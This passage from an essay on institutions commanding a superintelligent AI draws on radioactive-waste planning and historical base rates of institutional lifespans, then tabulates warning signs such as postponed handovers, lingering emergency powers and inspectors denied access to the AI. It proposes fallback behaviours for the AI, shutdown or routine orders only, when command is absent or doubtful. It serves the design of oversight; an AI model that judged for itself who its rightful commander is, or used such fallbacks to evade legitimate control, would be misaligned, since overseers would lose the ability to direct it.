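One objection is that judging plans by base rates like these would mean rejecting every long-term plan, including sensible ones. Radioactive waste, for example, stays dangerous for much longer than most governments last, and countries still have to put it somewhere.

Planners of radioactive waste sites already assume that institutions will fail. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Institutional requirements*, a US rule for low-level waste sites, nobody may rely on institutional controls for more than 100 years after the site passes to its long-term owner. In its *Licensing Requirements for Land Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (1982), the commission listed how long government control could be relied on among the "more judgmental aspects" and said that public workshops had helped it decide. Waste that would still be too dangerous after a century has to go deeper or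 behind a barrier designed to last 500 years.

The National Research Council's *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000) included the finding that "Institutional Controls Will Fail." It recommended overlapping safeguards, regular reviews and leaving later generations able to redo the work. It also warned against judging institutions more leniently than technology. The safety assessment for a high-level waste repository must consider any event with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years. If planners examined their hardware to that standard but assumed that officials would stay loyal, their plan would look much safer than it was.

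Base rates therefore count much more against plans that need one institution to last than against plans that still work after it fails. A plan that outlasts the institution is harder to make for command of a superintelligence than for nuclear waste, because waste becomes less radioactive with time and a buried barrier needs no orders. The nearest equivalent to the barrier would be a safe default for the AI whenever it has no rightful commander, such as shutting down or maintaining only essential services.

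The other objection, that a body carefully designed to last is not a typical case, is partly right, since design does seem to matter. Constitutions that were hard to amend had almost six times the yearly risk of those that were easy to amend. If good design could also give an institution a sixth of the yearly risk of an average empire, it would last 1,800 years on average and have a 76% chance of lasting 500 years. That would be a great improvement but still short of 90%.

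Many of the bodies in the record were designed to last. Monks founded abbeys to pray for as long as the world existed, and kings wrote succession laws for descendants they would never meet. The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation and Perpetual Union, was in force for eight years. Founders today know more history, but they have little tested advice to follow. Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, found surprisingly few data-driven studies of why some organisations last for centuries. A planner should therefore start from how long such bodies have usually lasted, and predict a longer life only for features that have helped other institutions last.

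### Signs that a plan has gone wrong

Founders can decide in advance what would count as evidence of failure, before anyone in command has a reason to explain it away.

| Step | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Forecasting | The founders quote the lifespans of states when their real worry is who holds command |
| Writing the charter | There is no rule for two rival claimants, or for an office with no rightful holder |
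| Choosing members for joint command | The members share a patron, a supplier or a single source of advice |
| Taking command | The institution starts work before inspectors have access to the AI |
| Ordinary rule | Recovery from each crisis takes longer, or the founding task keeps slipping down the agenda |
| Emergency | Special powers outlast the emergency that justified them |
| Review | Inspectors report regularly, but nobody can name an order that they stopped |
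| Handover | The commander postpones it, or appoints the people who will judge whether it is due |

Emergency powers deserve particular attention because they often begin lawfully and with public support. Rost cites research that found the rules for granting such powers tend to be stronger than the rules for ending them.

No single sign proves that a plan has gone wrong. Suppose that one plan in five has gone wrong by its first handover, and that commanders postpone the handover in 80% of those plans but only 10% of sound ones. A postponement then raises the chance that the plan has gone wrong from 20% to 67%. That is too uncertain to justify shutting everything down, but enough to justify a response that does little harm if the alarm is false. For example, the AI could accept only routine orders until outside inspectors had confirmed a new date.
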